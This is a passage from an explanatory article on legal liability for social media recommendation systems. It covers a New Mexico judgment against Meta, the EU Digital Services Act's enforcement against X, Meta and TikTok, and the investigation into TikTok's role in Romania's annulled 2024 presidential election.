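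Mathew refused to order refunds because the state had not shown a measurable financial loss. He also rejected the state's requested changes to Facebook's conduct, finding them too vague and too loosely connected to the statements at issue. The judgment therefore doesn't require Meta to alter its feed.

Free-speech groups object that the case in effect punishes moderation. FIRE, a free-expression group, points out that three of the five categories of statement had nothing to do with privacy. Jurors had to apply their own idea of hate speech to a platform with billions of posts to decide whether "we do not allow hate speech" was false. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no company can enforce its rules perfectly, and that companies will promise and disclose less if general statements of aims are treated as promises. It also notes that the judgment never mentions Section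 230.

These objections are stronger against some statements than others. Whether Facebook "allows" hate speech depends on a contested definition, but whether it profited from content its own staff had classed as hateful is closer to a question of fact. FIRE accepts that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. Section 230 doesn't excuse everything a company says about moderation. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue over Yahoo's specific promise to take down a harmful profile. It is harder to say whether a remark in a television interview is enough like such a promise.

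Meta has said it will appeal, so neither the verdict nor the amount is final. Its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Law professors interviewed by Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* expect the company to object to the counting of people who may never have seen the statements. Meta could also argue that the penalty breaches constitutional limits on excessive fines.

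### The Digital Services Act

American law on recommendations doesn't bind courts elsewhere, such as the Kenyan court hearing the case over Meareg Amare's killing. The European Union has largely avoided the question of whose speech a recommendation is. Its 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps an older rule that a platform isn't liable for an illegal post if it didn't know about the post, or removed it promptly after finding out. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that automatically recommending videos doesn't by itself mean a platform knows that one of them is illegal.

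The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to regularly assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their recommender systems, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to people's health. The European Commission, which supervises these duties, has to show that a company assessed or reduced a risk inadequately. It doesn't have to prove that a particular recommendation injured a particular person, the point on which the Buffalo claims failed. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

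These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data about the user's behaviour or interests. That version need not be chronological. A platform could show everyone the most popular videos in their country, which would still reward engagement. A Commission official said only 0.2 per cent of TikTok users choose this option, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

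Enforcement has been slow. By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings, formal accusations that a company can answer, but had fined only the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress and the social network X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The main cases against the social networks stood as follows.

| Company | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
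| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court |
| X | Illegal content, the Grok chatbot, recommender systems | Investigation open |
| Meta | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
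| Meta | Deceptive ads, disinformation, visibility of political content | Investigation open |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| TikTok | Risks to elections | Investigation open since December 2024 |

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, against X, for breaches unrelated to ranking. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, but X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, accusing the Commission of overreach, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026). American officials have also called the DSA a form of online censorship.

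That criticism has some basis, because the duty to reduce systemic risks covers lawful posts, and "public debate" is a vague thing to protect. A company unsure of what the Commission wants could demote legitimate political speech to be safe. That risk is smaller when the Commission asks for a change that doesn't depend on a post's viewpoint.

An official described the TikTok case of 6 November 2026 as the first to deal directly with a recommender based on engagement. The European Commission complains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed supplies. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop using watch time as a criterion, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní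 EK*. At present, tapping "not interested" may not outweigh the minutes a person has spent watching.

This would use regulation to replace the preferences users reveal through their behaviour with the ones they state. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over their feeds. When asked about radicalisation, an official told reporters that the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. So even this case won't establish whether engagement-based ranking promotes extremism.

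### Romania's annulled election

The investigation most relevant to politics concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, after the authorities released intelligence documents describing a campaign to promote him on TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December.

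Nearly two years later the investigation was still running and had expanded to include information from other European elections. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that TikTok's recommender systems are central to it. The Commission is examining whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit those systems, how the company handled paid political content, and whether it took account of Romania's language and circumstances. Unnamed sources quoted in Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* expected the investigation to conclude in late 2026 or early 2027.

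Even a finding against TikTok would not show that its algorithm caused Georgescu to win the first round. Fake accounts can generate views and likes that lead a ranking system to amplify a deception someone else began. Many people may also have voted for him for reasons unrelated to TikTok. The Commission can fine the company without separating these causes, because TikTok's legal duty is to prepare for the risk, whether or not that risk affected the result.
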